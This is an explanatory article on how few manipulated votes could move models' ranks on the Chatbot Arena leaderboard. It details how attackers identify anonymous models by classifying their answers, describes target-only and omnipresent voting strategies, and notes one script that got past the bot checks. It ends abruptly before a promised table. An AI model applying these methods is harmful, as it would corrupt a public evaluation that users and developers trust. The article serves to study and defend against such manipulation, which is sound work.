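# How many votes it takes to manipulate Chatbot Arena rankings

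## How votes become a rank, and why a few can move it

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operator uses these votes to calculate a score for each model and ranks the models by score. AI companies use the ranking to market their models, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. This gives some people a reason to vote for a model regardless of its answers. In January 2025, two research groups used simulations to estimate how many dishonest votes would move a model up or down. Yangsibo Huang's group estimated roughly a thousand and Rui Min's estimated hundreds, but the two figures count different things.

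The platform began in 2023 as an academic project at UC Berkeley, run by the research collective LMSYS. It moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It then became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026.

### From a battle to a score

Each comparison is called a battle. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor enters a prompt, reads both answers and votes, and only then sees the models' names. Follow-up prompts go to the same two models until the visitor votes, and then the platform draws a new pair.

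Only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but those votes don't count. An attacker therefore can't promote a model (the target model) by selecting it and voting for it fifty times. They have to wait until the platform happens to draw it, then recognise it from its answer alone. Working out which model wrote an answer before voting is called de-anonymization.

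Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Each model gets a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 400 puts the ratings on the same scale as chess Elo. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. If A leads by 10 points, the power of ten is about 0.944, so A wins 1/1.944 of the battles, or 51.4%. With a 100-point lead, A wins 64%. Chess Elo adjusts two players' ratings after each game, whereas Arena fits all ratings to all the votes together, choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

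Arena then ranks the models by score, with no ties. Beside each rank it shows a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given the margins of error on all the scores. The number of votes needed to raise a model's rank therefore depends on how far ahead the next model's score is and how hard it is to shift the model's own score. The gap to the next model can be a single point, even for a model that scores far above the one below it.

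### What one vote buys

How far does one vote shift a score? What follows is a back-of-the-envelope approximation, not a figure from Arena or from either simulation.

If a model has n votes and wins half its battles, k extra wins raise its win rate by roughly k/(2n), or 50k/n percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 6.95 rating points, so the model gains about 347k/n points if every other model's score stays fixed.

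Suppose the target model has 20,000 votes and trails the next model by 5 points. Closing the gap takes about 290 extra wins (5 × 20,000 / 347). Each is a manipulated vote, one cast to move a chosen model's rank regardless of the quality of the answers.

The attacker also needs the target model to appear. If the platform draws two models uniformly from a pool of 129, the target model appears in 2/129 of battles, or 1.6%, so the attacker needs about 18,600 battles to get 290 chances to vote for it. Every battle the attacker starts counts as an interaction, whether or not they vote. In about 18,300 of these, the attacker reads two answers, concludes that the target model is absent, and moves on.

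In this example, the attack takes 290 manipulated votes and 18,600 interactions. Either number is a correct measure of its size, but a headline figure that doesn't specify which one it counts could be off by a factor of 64. Doubling the pool of models doubles the interactions but not the manipulated votes, while doubling the votes the target model already has doubles both. A defence that slows down every battle affects all 18,600 interactions, while one that looks for suspicious votes has only the 290 manipulated votes to detect.

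By the same arithmetic, chance alone gives a model with n votes a 95% margin of error of about 680/√n points, or 4.8 points at 20,000 votes. The 290 manipulated votes thus move the model about as far as chance differences in who voted might have, which is a large part of why so few are enough.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models on its text leaderboard on 22 November. The effect of a few hundred more votes depends on how many the target model already has, and hardly at all on the total. The leading models often have few votes because they are new.

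The table below uses the scores and vote counts that Arena published in mid-November. The names come from the board that Arena (2026) dated 18 November. The last column applies the 347k/n rule.

| Model | Score | Votes | Points behind the model above | Extra wins to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 | 4,273 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 | 20,779 | 4 | about 240 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 | 12,696 | 11 | about 400 |
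| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 15,793 | 4 | about 180 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 45,469 | 3 | about 390 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 84,375 | 1 | about 240 |

Claude Opus 4.6 already has four times as many votes as Gemini 4 Argon, so it needs four times as many new votes to gain a point. It would need about 5,600 new votes to reach first place.

Lowering a rival's score can take far fewer votes than raising the target model's. Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,273 votes, so about 50 extra losses would have erased its 4-point lead, while Argon would have needed 240 extra wins to catch up. The score of a model that has just joined the board is even easier to move. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, though it typically waits for more, and at 1,000 votes a 5-point change takes about 14 extra votes.

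The rule fits the live board fairly well. It predicts margins of error of 10.4, 4.7 and 2.3 points for Carbon, Argon and Opus 4.6, and Arena showed 10, 5 and 3. The vote counts in the last column are less reliable. Arena rounds scores to whole points, so a displayed gap of 1 could be anything from almost 0 to almost 2. Leading models also win more than half their battles, so an extra win moves their score less and an extra loss moves it more. At a 60% win rate, k extra wins add about 290k/n points and k extra losses subtract about 434k/n. The gaps also change on their own, as when Carbon's lead over Argon grew from 4 points to 7 by 22 November.

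It is harder to estimate how many interactions these votes would take. The board still lists LLaMA 13B and other models from 2023, but Arena retires old models from battles, so the chance of drawing a given model is not 2/427. If 100 models were in rotation (an assumed figure), Argon's 240 votes would take about 12,000 interactions.

The draw is not quite uniform. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave more draws for new and leading models as an example of such an adjustment. An attacker would most likely target those models, and if the platform draws the target model twice as often, the attack takes half the interactions. Some draws also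 go to unreleased models under code names.

The number of manipulated votes is uncertain for a different reason, which is that the printed vote count only approximates the n in the rule. Arena reweights the votes when it fits the scores, so that drawing some models more often than others does not bias the result. A vote in a rarely drawn pairing can therefore count for more than one in a common pairing. The fit also corrects for the style of the answers. Since May 2026 it has included votes from battles that Arena inserts into a tenth of its one-model chats, with corrections for two biases found in them, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The rule is good for estimating the order of magnitude, but its second digit is unreliable.

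### Fragile without an attacker

A ranking can depend on a handful of votes even if everyone votes honestly. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied an older set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that the platform had released to researchers. They looked for a very small group of votes whose removal would change which model came first. (The first author is Jenny Huang of MIT, not the Yangsibo Huang of the simulation.)

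Testing every group of votes is infeasible, since there are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two. The researchers therefore adapted a shortcut from statistics, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. For a pair of closely ranked models, it estimates how much the gap between them would change without each vote. It then removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and refits the Bradley-Terry model to the rest. The refit confirms every change of rank they report. The search can miss a smaller group that would also change the ranking, so the reported counts are upper limits on the minimum number of votes needed.

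Removing just two votes, 0.003% of the data, made GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview swap first and second place. In both votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a far weaker model, once to Vicuna-13b and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Upsets like these affect Bradley-Terry scores most, because a vote has more influence when the fitted scores make its outcome less likely. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it chose the GPT-4 answer both times. The Decoder quoted Tamara Broderick, the senior author, as saying of the people who cast such votes that "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention".

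A few votes can change which model ranks first mostly because the gap between the leading models is narrow. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted every battle involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals to change which model ranked first. When they deleted the second to fifth models, it took 63. Further down the original list, removing a single vote changed which models made the top ten. Professional basketball rankings are similarly sensitive, as removing 17 of 109,892 games changed which team ranked first. MT-bench, a smaller test in which mostly expert judges compare answers to 80 carefully written questions, was far more robust, and changing its top rank took 92 removals out of 3,355.

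Treating models with overlapping margins of error as tied helps only somewhat, since removing 29 votes still changed the group in first place.

The researchers chose the two votes with hindsight, from a complete record, as the ones that mattered most. Two is far below either simulation's figure, but it is not the number of votes an attack would take. An attacker can't delete other people's votes or arrange for a favourite to meet a particular opponent, and has to add votes in whatever battles the platform assigns. Removing votes at random is the fairer comparison, and it has much less effect. When the researchers removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 of them, the leader kept its place in 77 trials out of 100.

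The dataset was also far smaller than the live board, and its top two models were nearly tied. An attacker who found such a narrow gap today could also change a rank with few votes, whether by adding or removing them. Every vote that the researchers removed to change a rank came from a battle involving at least one of the two models that traded places, whereas Min's group found that added votes can move a target model even when they come from battles it took no part in.

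## Voting only when the target model appears: the estimate of Huang et al.

The simplest way to attack the ranking is target-only voting, in which an attacker enters a prompt, checks whether either answer comes from the target model, and votes for that answer if so. Otherwise, the attacker moves on without voting. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) measured how far such votes could move a model in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They posted their first version in December 2024, a month before Yangsibo Huang's group posted its own estimate.

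They took about 55,000 votes on 64 models, which Chatbot Arena had released to researchers, and treated the resulting ranking as the true one. They then changed a share of the votes and tracked three models that ranked 21st, 36th and 39th. Their headline finding is that 10% of bad votes can move a model by up to 5 places. That matches their results for careless visitors who vote at random. Deliberate votes for the target model did more: at 10%, the three models rose 4, 7 and 11 places. (The published table prints the last of these, a rise from 39th to 28th, as 9.)

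The three models together appeared in under 10% of the dataset. On the most natural reading, the 10% is a share of those models' battles, which comes to fewer than 550 votes for all three, or a few hundred per model at most. The leaderboard was about a thirtieth the size of the one Huang et al. used.

### Recognising the target model

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested two methods of de-anonymization on 22 models from 2024, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Three members of the Chatbot Arena team co-wrote the paper.

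The first method is to ask the model what it is. Across five phrasings of the question, the success rate varied by model and wording from 0% to 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers identified it at least 98% of the time under every phrasing, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's never did. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that Chatbot Arena discards votes from battles in which an answer reveals the model's identity, so the method is of little use for changing a model's rank.

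The second method uses only the wording of the answers. The attacker chooses a prompt in advance, collects many models' answers to it, and trains a simple classifier to separate the target model's answers from the rest. The classifier uses word counts, and some versions give less weight to words that most answers share. Since every answer responds to the same prompt, the differences between them come mostly from the models' habits of phrasing. For most of the 22 models, the classifier was more than 95% accurate.

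Each classifier covers a single prompt, so the attacker has to reuse prompts or keep training new classifiers. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tested word counts on newer models without a separate classifier for each prompt. They showed the detector one answer from the target model and one from another model, so guessing would be right half the time. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, the detector using word counts identified the target's answer 71% of the time for GPT-4o, 85% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their own detector, a small language model trained to recognise one target, reached 91%, 95% and 100%. An attacker can therefore do without prepared prompts but needs a more elaborate detector. However, every test pair contained the target model, and battles on the live site rarely do.

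### The simulation

Huang and colleagues based their estimate on a copy of the platform's voting records, which held 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users on 129 models. About a third of the votes were ties.

Each run starts from the ranking that these votes produce. The simulation draws two models for a battle, and a detector with an assumed accuracy of 95% looks for the target model. If the detector finds the target, the attacker votes for that model, or against it when the aim is to lower its rank. Otherwise the attacker abstains. The simulation recomputes the ranks after every 1,000 interactions, and the run ends when the target model reaches the chosen place.

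The table shows some of the results from the preprint. The last column is the number of interactions divided by the number of votes. It should be near 64.5, since the target model appears in 2 of every 129 battles.

| Target model | Move | Manipulated votes | Interactions | Interactions per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 66 |
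| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 | 79 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 63 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 | 65 |

The abstract's "roughly a thousand votes" is an order of magnitude for results that range from 126 votes to more than 3,000, and it assumes a platform without bot protection or other defences. The phrase also appears in the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. In the preprint, Huang and colleagues specify that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving it up to four places rarely takes more than 5,000.

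Some places take far more interactions to gain than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached fourth place after 18,000 interactions, third after 144,000, second after 184,000 and first after 206,000. Overtaking the third-placed model took 126,000 interactions, more than the rest of the climb combined.

### Why low-ranked models are cheaper to move

Huang and colleagues found that low-ranked models needed, on average, 30% as many manipulated votes as high-ranked ones to rise a few places. This is mainly because low-ranked models already have fewer votes. LLaMA 13B, for example, had 2,443, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703.

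A low win rate also makes a model easier to raise. By the previous section's approximation, a model with n votes and a 20% win rate gains about 868/n points from an extra win, compared with 347/n at a 50% win rate. It loses only about 217/n from an extra loss. This may partly explain why pushing ChatGLM-6B down from 125th place to last took 574 votes, more than LLaMA 13B needed to rise the same distance. ChatGLM-6B also started with twice as many votes.

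LLaMA 13B needed 381 votes to climb four places, about an eighth of the 3,127 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed. The fraction was larger than a twentieth, LLaMA 13B's share of Claude's existing vote count, because the models at the bottom were further apart in rating. By the same approximation, 3,127 votes would raise Claude's rating by roughly 23 points, while 381 votes would raise LLaMA 13B's by 50 points or more.

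Further up the ranking, the models' scores were closer together. With a perfect detector, LLaMA 13B needed 415 votes to gain its first five places and 861 to gain its first twenty, but only 385 more to gain another thirty. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found a similar pattern in a separate set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. The best predictor of how far manipulated votes could lift a model was the number of rivals within 50 points above it; the number of votes it already had mattered less. The number of places gained is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the scores are also given.

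### Two entries that don't fit

Two entries in the preprint's tables contradict the claim that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236 votes, and lowering the third-placed model to fourth took 3,125. Huang and colleagues note that the third-placed model was unusually hard to pass and to lower, but they keep the general claim. It holds for most of the one-place moves they list, but not for these two near the top of the ranking, where a company would most want to gain a place.

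The first of these entries is also inconsistent with the 1.6% appearance rate. The table lists 24,000 interactions for the 1,236 votes, or one vote in every 19 battles. At a 1.6% rate, the target model would appear in only about 372 of 24,000 battles, and collecting 1,236 votes would take about 80,000 battles.

One of the two numbers is probably a misprint, and the interaction count seems more likely to be wrong. The fifth-placed model was only 322 votes behind the fourth and needed 144,000 interactions to reach third, so 80,000 is a much more plausible count for the fourth-placed model than 24,000.

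### Counting the false alarms

When the target model rarely appears, a detector that is right 95% of the time is wrong in most of the battles where it reports the target. Of 10,000 battles, about 155 contain the target, and the detector finds about 147 of them. If it reports the target in 5% of the other 9,845 battles, it produces about 490 false alarms. More than three-quarters of the attacker's votes would then go to other models. Checking the two answers separately, with a 5% error rate on each, would nearly double the false alarms.

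The published vote counts don't seem to include these stray votes. If they did, the attacker would vote in 6.4% of all battles. The preprint lists twenty moves among the five lowest-ranked models, which together took 6,284 votes over 407,000 interactions. That is a rate of 1.54%, almost exactly the rate at which the target model appears, so the tables seem to count only votes in battles that really contained the target. Min and colleagues describe the counts slightly differently, as the number of battles "predicted to involve" the target model. The two counts would be similar only if the detector raised hardly any false alarms.

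An attacker whose detector sometimes misses the target model and sometimes mistakes other models for it would have to cast about four times as many votes as the published estimate. Moving from fifth to fourth would take about 1,150 votes instead of 322, and moving from fifth to first about 13,200 instead of 3,127. Most of these votes would favour models the attacker has no interest in, which matters to anyone trying to detect the attack from the votes.

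The stray votes probably don't slow the attack much. In a further test, Huang and colleagues had the attacker vote for a random model whenever the detector found no target. Climbing from fifth to first then took 192,000 interactions instead of 206,000, and climbing from fifth to fourth took 16,000 instead of 18,000. Votes spread randomly over 128 other models apparently have little effect on any one of them. A real detector's mistakes, though, would fall mostly on models that write like the target. Some of those could be close rivals, and stray votes for them would seriously hinder the attack.

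Huang and colleagues also varied the detector's accuracy. Raising LLaMA 13B by 50 places took 1,246 votes and 80,000 interactions with a perfect detector, and 1,383 votes and 100,000 interactions with one that was 90% accurate. A less accurate detector misses more of the useful battles, so the number of interactions rose faster than the number of votes. If the detector also raised false alarms in a tenth of the battles without the target, the attacker would have cast about 9,800 stray votes on top of the 1,383. The tables support the conclusion that an imperfect detector is good enough to change a rank, but they are much weaker evidence of how many votes the attacker would cast in total.

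For some attackers, even a 5% false-alarm rate is optimistic. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the target model's own word probabilities, and their detector still wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of other models' answers. In a test by Fleisig and colleagues, a quarter of the answers came from the target model. For most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, more than 80% of the flagged answers were the target's. For three GPT models, the share was only 40% to 50%. If only one answer in 129 came from the target and the error rates stayed the same, a share of 80% would fall to about 9%.

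A company that promotes its own model can recognize it much more easily. Huang and colleagues point out that the company can record everything the model writes through its paid service and check whether a response in the Arena matches exactly. This should produce almost no false alarms, so the published vote counts fit this attacker best.

### Other data and faster draws

Min and colleagues ran target-only voting on essentially the same records, as a baseline for their own method. With perfect recognition of the target model, 20,000 interactions raised six models by an average of four places. About 310 of those interactions would have included the target model, which is close to the 381 votes and 24,000 interactions that LLaMA 13B needed to rise four places. The two groups got similar answers with separate code, but they shared the data and the assumption that models are drawn almost uniformly.

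Cho and Kim repeated the simulation on about 140,000 battles that the platform released in July 2025, this time with their trained detector. OpenAI's o3 started in fifth place and reached fourth after 37 votes and 1,000 interactions, then first after 1,618 votes and 45,800 interactions. First place took about half as many votes as in Huang's simulation but less than a quarter of the interactions. The attacker could vote once in every 28 battles instead of once in every 66, which suggests the pool of models was smaller. The number of votes did not shrink in proportion to the dataset, which was about a twelfth the size of Huang's.

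On the live site, an attacker could need far fewer interactions if the target model is new. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a script to submit 100 prompts to Chatbot Arena. The script got past the bot checks and cast only tie votes, to avoid contaminating the data. A fifth of the answers came from two models, Yi-Lightning and Yi-Lightning-lite, which their developer released two days later. These answers were split evenly between the two, so each model took part in about 20 of the 100 battles. At that rate, an attacker could collect 322 votes in about 1,600 interactions, rather than 18,000. A model that new would probably need fewer than 322 votes to gain a place.

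## Voting in every battle: the estimate of Min et al. and later tests

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips about 98% of battles. Min and colleagues proposed omnipresent voting, in which the attacker tries to recognise both models in every battle and casts whichever vote most helps the target, even when the target is not one of the two.

### How a vote between B and C moves A

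Suppose a leaderboard has three models, A, B and C, and each pair has fought 100 battles. B won 51 of its battles against A, and A and B each won 60 against C. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 5 points ahead of A. An attacker who wants A in first place then votes for C in several new battles between B and C. After four such votes, A ranks first, even though it took part in none of the new battles.

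The fit sets the ratings so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each new loss to C lowers B's rating while A's record stays the same, and B started with only a small lead. Three votes for A over B would also have put A first, but getting there with votes for A over C would have taken six. A vote against a close rival can therefore do more to raise the target model's rank than a vote for the target model against a weak opponent.

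A vote between B and C also shifts A's score, because that score depends on the strength of A's opponents as well as A's results against them. Min and colleagues give an informal proof that this happens whenever A has battled B or C. The proof doesn't establish how large the shift is, and a change in score doesn't necessarily change a rank.

### Two rules for choosing the vote

Omni-BT is a strategy for an attacker who has the full record of votes. In each battle the attacker can vote for either model, call a tie or abstain. The attacker adds each possible result to the record in turn, refits all the ratings, and picks the option that gives the target model the highest score relative to the model ranked just above it. Min and colleagues also tried maximising the target model's own score, but the gains were smaller and less steady.

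Omni-On needs only the scores on the public leaderboard. Instead of refitting, the attacker estimates the effect of a vote with the update that chess Elo uses after a single game:

new R_A = R_A + μ(γ − P(A beats B))

Here γ is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses, and μ sets the step size. The attacker adds up the target model's predicted win rates against the two models at their new ratings and picks the option with the highest total.

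In practice, this means voting against whichever model is closer in rating to the target. This is because the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, and a predicted win rate changes fastest when the two ratings are close. Battles that include the target must be an exception, since the formula as printed would favour a vote against it. The simulation evidently handles these battles correctly, because the target gained more places when it appeared more often.

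Omni-On works best if the attacker never updates the public scores with their own estimates. When Min and colleagues updated the scores after each vote, Omni-On did worse than target-only voting.

### Fewer battles, many more votes

Min and colleagues used essentially the same 1.7 million votes as Huang's. They treated 90% as the existing record and held back the rest to represent other visitors' votes. They chose six target models with an average starting rank of 92nd, including Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B-Chat. In the main simulation, the attacker knew the identity of every model, each model was equally likely to be drawn, and nobody else voted.

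The table gives the average number of places gained. The second column is an estimate based on the 1.6% appearance rate, and the other figures come from the preprint.

| Battles | Votes cast in target-only voting | Target-only gain | Omni-BT gain | Omni-On gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 80 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | about 155 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 20,000 | about 310 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 465 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
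| 50,000 | about 775 | 13 | 22 | 21 |

These target-only figures are for an attacker who abstains when the target model is absent. The average gain of four places in the previous section seems to cover all four versions of the attack that Min and colleagues tried, including those in which the attacker votes for a tie or at random in the other battles.

Omnipresent voting raises a model's rank in fewer battles than target-only voting, but it takes far more manipulated votes. It gained five places after 5,000 battles, whereas target-only voting needed 20,000. Over 20,000 battles, the target-only attacker cast about 310 votes and gained five places, or roughly 60 votes per place. The omnipresent attacker voted in nearly all 20,000 battles and gained ten places, or roughly 2,000 votes per place.

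Min and colleagues call their method more efficient, and they note that their "votes" are what Huang's group calls "interactions". The method does require an attacker to start fewer battles, but not to cast fewer votes.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Min and colleagues then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, apparently with 20,000 battles in each test. When they hid the models' identities in half the battles, Omni-BT gained four places instead of ten, and Omni-On gained six. They suggest Omni-On holds up better because it keeps using the original public scores. With Omni-BT, a misidentified model enters the attacker's copy of the record and distorts later choices.

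In another test, the platform never drew the target model. Target-only voting did not raise the target's rank, but Omni-BT still raised it by five places and Omni-On by six. This is the clearest evidence that votes in battles between other models can change the target's rank, and it suggests that those votes account for about half of the usual gain.

Honest votes cast during the attack made little difference. With 100,000 of them, Omni-BT still gained ten places and Omni-On eight. But this was a mild test, since those votes added only about 7% to the existing record.

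### The evidence for "hundreds"

In the preprint's abstract and introduction, Min and colleagues wrote that improving a model's rank takes "only hundreds of" new votes. They kept the phrase in the abstract published at ICML in July 2025, and wrote in a summary for general readers that even hundreds of rigged votes can manipulate the platform.

The smallest attack in the preprint's tables is ten times that size. Omni-BT used 5,000 votes to raise the target model five places, which is 1,000 votes per place. In the opening demonstration, Phi-3-small rose 15 places over about 27,000 votes, or about 1,800 votes per place.

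The first places gained may have taken fewer votes than the later ones. Omni-BT gained five places with its first 5,000 votes and only one with the next 5,000, so some models might have moved up after a few hundred votes. A rough calculation suggests that this would happen only if they were almost tied with the model above. In 500 battles, the target model would appear about eight times, and so would the model above it. With an average of about 23,000 votes per model, those 16 votes would narrow the gap by about 0.2 points. Even if the other votes tripled the effect, the gap would shrink by less than a point.

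Hundreds of votes could plausibly move a model one place at a favorable point in the rankings, but the tables support "thousands". Jenny Huang's group later restated the claim more strongly, writing in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million can "significantly change the top model rankings".

The preprint's own results for leading models don't support that. Min and colleagues also tested the 22 better-known models that Yangsibo Huang's group had used for de-anonymization, apparently again with 20,000 votes. Omni-BT raised the models by an average of 2.0 places and Omni-On by 2.1, compared with 0.9 for target-only voting. For the six models that started in the top ten, Omni-BT's average gain was 1.3 places. GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place under both rules.

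Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, the same move that took 18,000 battles and 322 votes in Huang's simulation. For this model, voting in every battle did not clearly reduce the number of battles needed, and it required about 60 times as many votes.

Having the full record didn't always help. GPT-4-1106-preview stayed in 12th place under Omni-BT but reached fifth under Omni-On. This may be because Omni-BT focuses on the model just above the target, so it can stall when that model is hard to pass, while Omni-On lowers the scores of all models rated close to the target.

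### A case study with a real classifier

In these simulations, the attacker knew either all the models' identities or all but a fixed share of them. For a more realistic case study, Min and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise models from their answers. They took 25 models and about 23,000 English-language votes from the full record. They collected each model's answers to 4,000 prompts from Reddit or Quora and fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa, to tell the 25 apart. Training took a few hours on two graphics processors.

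On new prompts, the classifier identified the right model 79% of the time and had it among its top five guesses 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it identifies both models correctly in about 62% of battles. This is close to the earlier test with 40% of identities hidden, in which Omni-BT gained five places and Omni-On gained six.

Min and colleagues also tested the classifier on answers from the live platform, collected in the mode that shows the models' names. It correctly identified 161 of 180 answers to new prompts. But the answers came from only three models, and an attacker on the full site would have to tell apart far more than 25.

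Omni-BT raised four target models by an average of about five places, and Omni-On raised them by about three. Target-only voting gained just under two places, even with perfect recognition of the target model. The main experiments reused the prompts the classifier was trained on, which makes recognition easier. Min and colleagues report that both omnipresent rules still worked with new prompts, and also when they added five models the classifier had never seen.

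Omni-On's three-place gain better indicates what a real attacker could achieve, because Omni-BT needs the full record of votes and the case study assumes that the attacker sees only the public scores. An attacker could get older votes from the platform's public data releases, but not votes cast after the latest release.

The leaderboard was also very small, with an average of about 1,800 votes per model, so an extra win moved a score about 13 times as far as on the full board. The target model also appeared in 8% of battles instead of 1.6%. Min and colleagues don't state how many manipulated votes they used, so we can't calculate how many it took to gain each place. If "hundreds" of votes were enough in any of their tests, it was most likely in this one.

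Correcting the scores for answer length, as the platform did on a separate leaderboard, did not stop the attack. The average gain across both rules was still about four places. Vicuna-7B did better than before, rising from 21st to eighth under Omni-BT in one run.

### Voting for the worse answer

Fleisig and colleagues tested omnipresent voting on the set of about 100,000 votes and 55 models from the previous section. They compared two rules, with up to 10,000 added votes. Under the greedy rule, which resembles Omni-BT, the attacker recalculates the scores for each possible winner and picks the one that helps the target model most. Under the other, much simpler rule, the attacker votes for the target model if it is present and for the worse answer otherwise.

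The simple rule requires the attacker to recognise only one model and calculate nothing. It probably works because votes for worse answers pull all the scores closer together, so a small rise moves the target model past more rivals.

The greedy rule raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. The simple rule raised them by up to 15 places, and 21 rose by more than ten. But the simple rule brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the greedy rule. As with GPT-4-1106-preview, choosing the best vote at each step did not always lead to the best final rank.

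Smaller gains took far fewer manipulated votes. Many of the models could rise two or three places with under 2,000. These results assume that the attacker can identify the models.

Two thousand votes were 2% of this dataset. For the 22 better-known models, Min and colleagues gained about two places with 20,000 votes, or 1.3% of the votes already in their dataset. The vote counts differ by a factor of ten but are similar as shares of the data.

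Fleisig and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset from a quarter to twice the original and found that the votes needed grew roughly in proportion. If moving a model two or three places takes 2% of all votes, it would take about 185,000 votes on Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million. This estimate is probably too high. The enlarged datasets contained the same 55 models, so each model's vote count grew with the total, but on the live leaderboard many votes belong to retired models and the leading models often have few.

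An attacker can raise a model's rank even with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues added battles in the language that best suited the target model and left the results honest. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. These runs used up to 10,000 extra battles, though as few as 500 changed some ranks. The attacker only needs to know where the target is unusually strong, and doesn't have to recognise any model.

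### Added, removed and reversed votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) compared the effects of adding, removing and reversing votes. They estimated how much each change would shift the gap between two models, applied the most effective changes, and refitted the scores to check the result.

On the 57,477 votes from the fragility study, the researchers changed which model ranked first by reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine. Jenny Huang's group had needed to remove only two votes from the same data, so these counts are not necessarily the smallest possible. Nine added votes were enough even when the higher-rated model won every added battle, though the researchers chose which models met.

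Putting one model above another with no overlap between their margins of error took about 13 times as many changes as just raising its score above the other's, on average across the datasets and types of change. For example, two added votes were enough to lift the 23rd-placed model's score above the 22nd's, but it took 26 to do so without overlap.

On three other AI leaderboards, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found no set of added votes that changed the top model, even when adding as many as 5% of the total. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because reversing 25 votes changed the leader on one of these leaderboards, Vision Arena. By the paper's formulas, adding a loss for a favoured model has at least half the effect of reversing one of its wins, so about 50 added votes should have been enough. The search seems to allow each pairing and result only once, so it would quickly run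 out of useful votes on a board with few models, but a real attacker could cast the same vote repeatedly.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a test closer to a live attack, in which the attacker could not choose the pairings. The attacker saw one pair of models at a time and could vote for either, call a tie or discard the pair. The attacker tried to move a target model up or down across a single rank boundary. Their method took about 74 actions on average, compared with about 92 for Omni-On.

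These figures show that fewer than a hundred votes can be enough to shift a ranking by one place on a small leaderboard, but they are averages over seven very different datasets, including professional basketball and a set of only 278 tennis matches. Each run also stopped after 120 pairs, so the averages understate the number of votes needed wherever the attack had not succeeded by then.

The comparison with Omni-On is not quite fair either. The new method uses the full record of votes, as Omni-BT does, while Omni-On uses only the public scores. The published steps for Omni-On also make no exception for battles that include the target model. If the code followed them exactly, the Omni-On attacker would have voted against the model it was supposed to promote.

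## What the countermeasures do to the number and cost of votes

The estimates so far are for a platform with almost no defences. Huang and colleagues told the Chatbot Arena team about their attack in August 2024 and then worked with the team on countermeasures. Min and colleagues contacted the platform in September 2024. The platform wrote in a note in Huang's January 2025 preprint that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

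### Which defences are in force

The platform had several defences before either paper appeared. Zhao and colleagues listed them in late 2024: bot detection by the security company Cloudflare, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, a filter for heavily repeated prompts, and a check that compared each IP address's votes with the pattern of past votes. The platform also discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name.

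In January 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that the platform was adding user login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. Zhao and colleagues had already listed reCAPTCHA as in use. Huang and colleagues still described both as "being integrated" in the abstract they published in July 2025.

The last column of the table is based on Arena's current policy, its FAQ and its leaderboard changelog.

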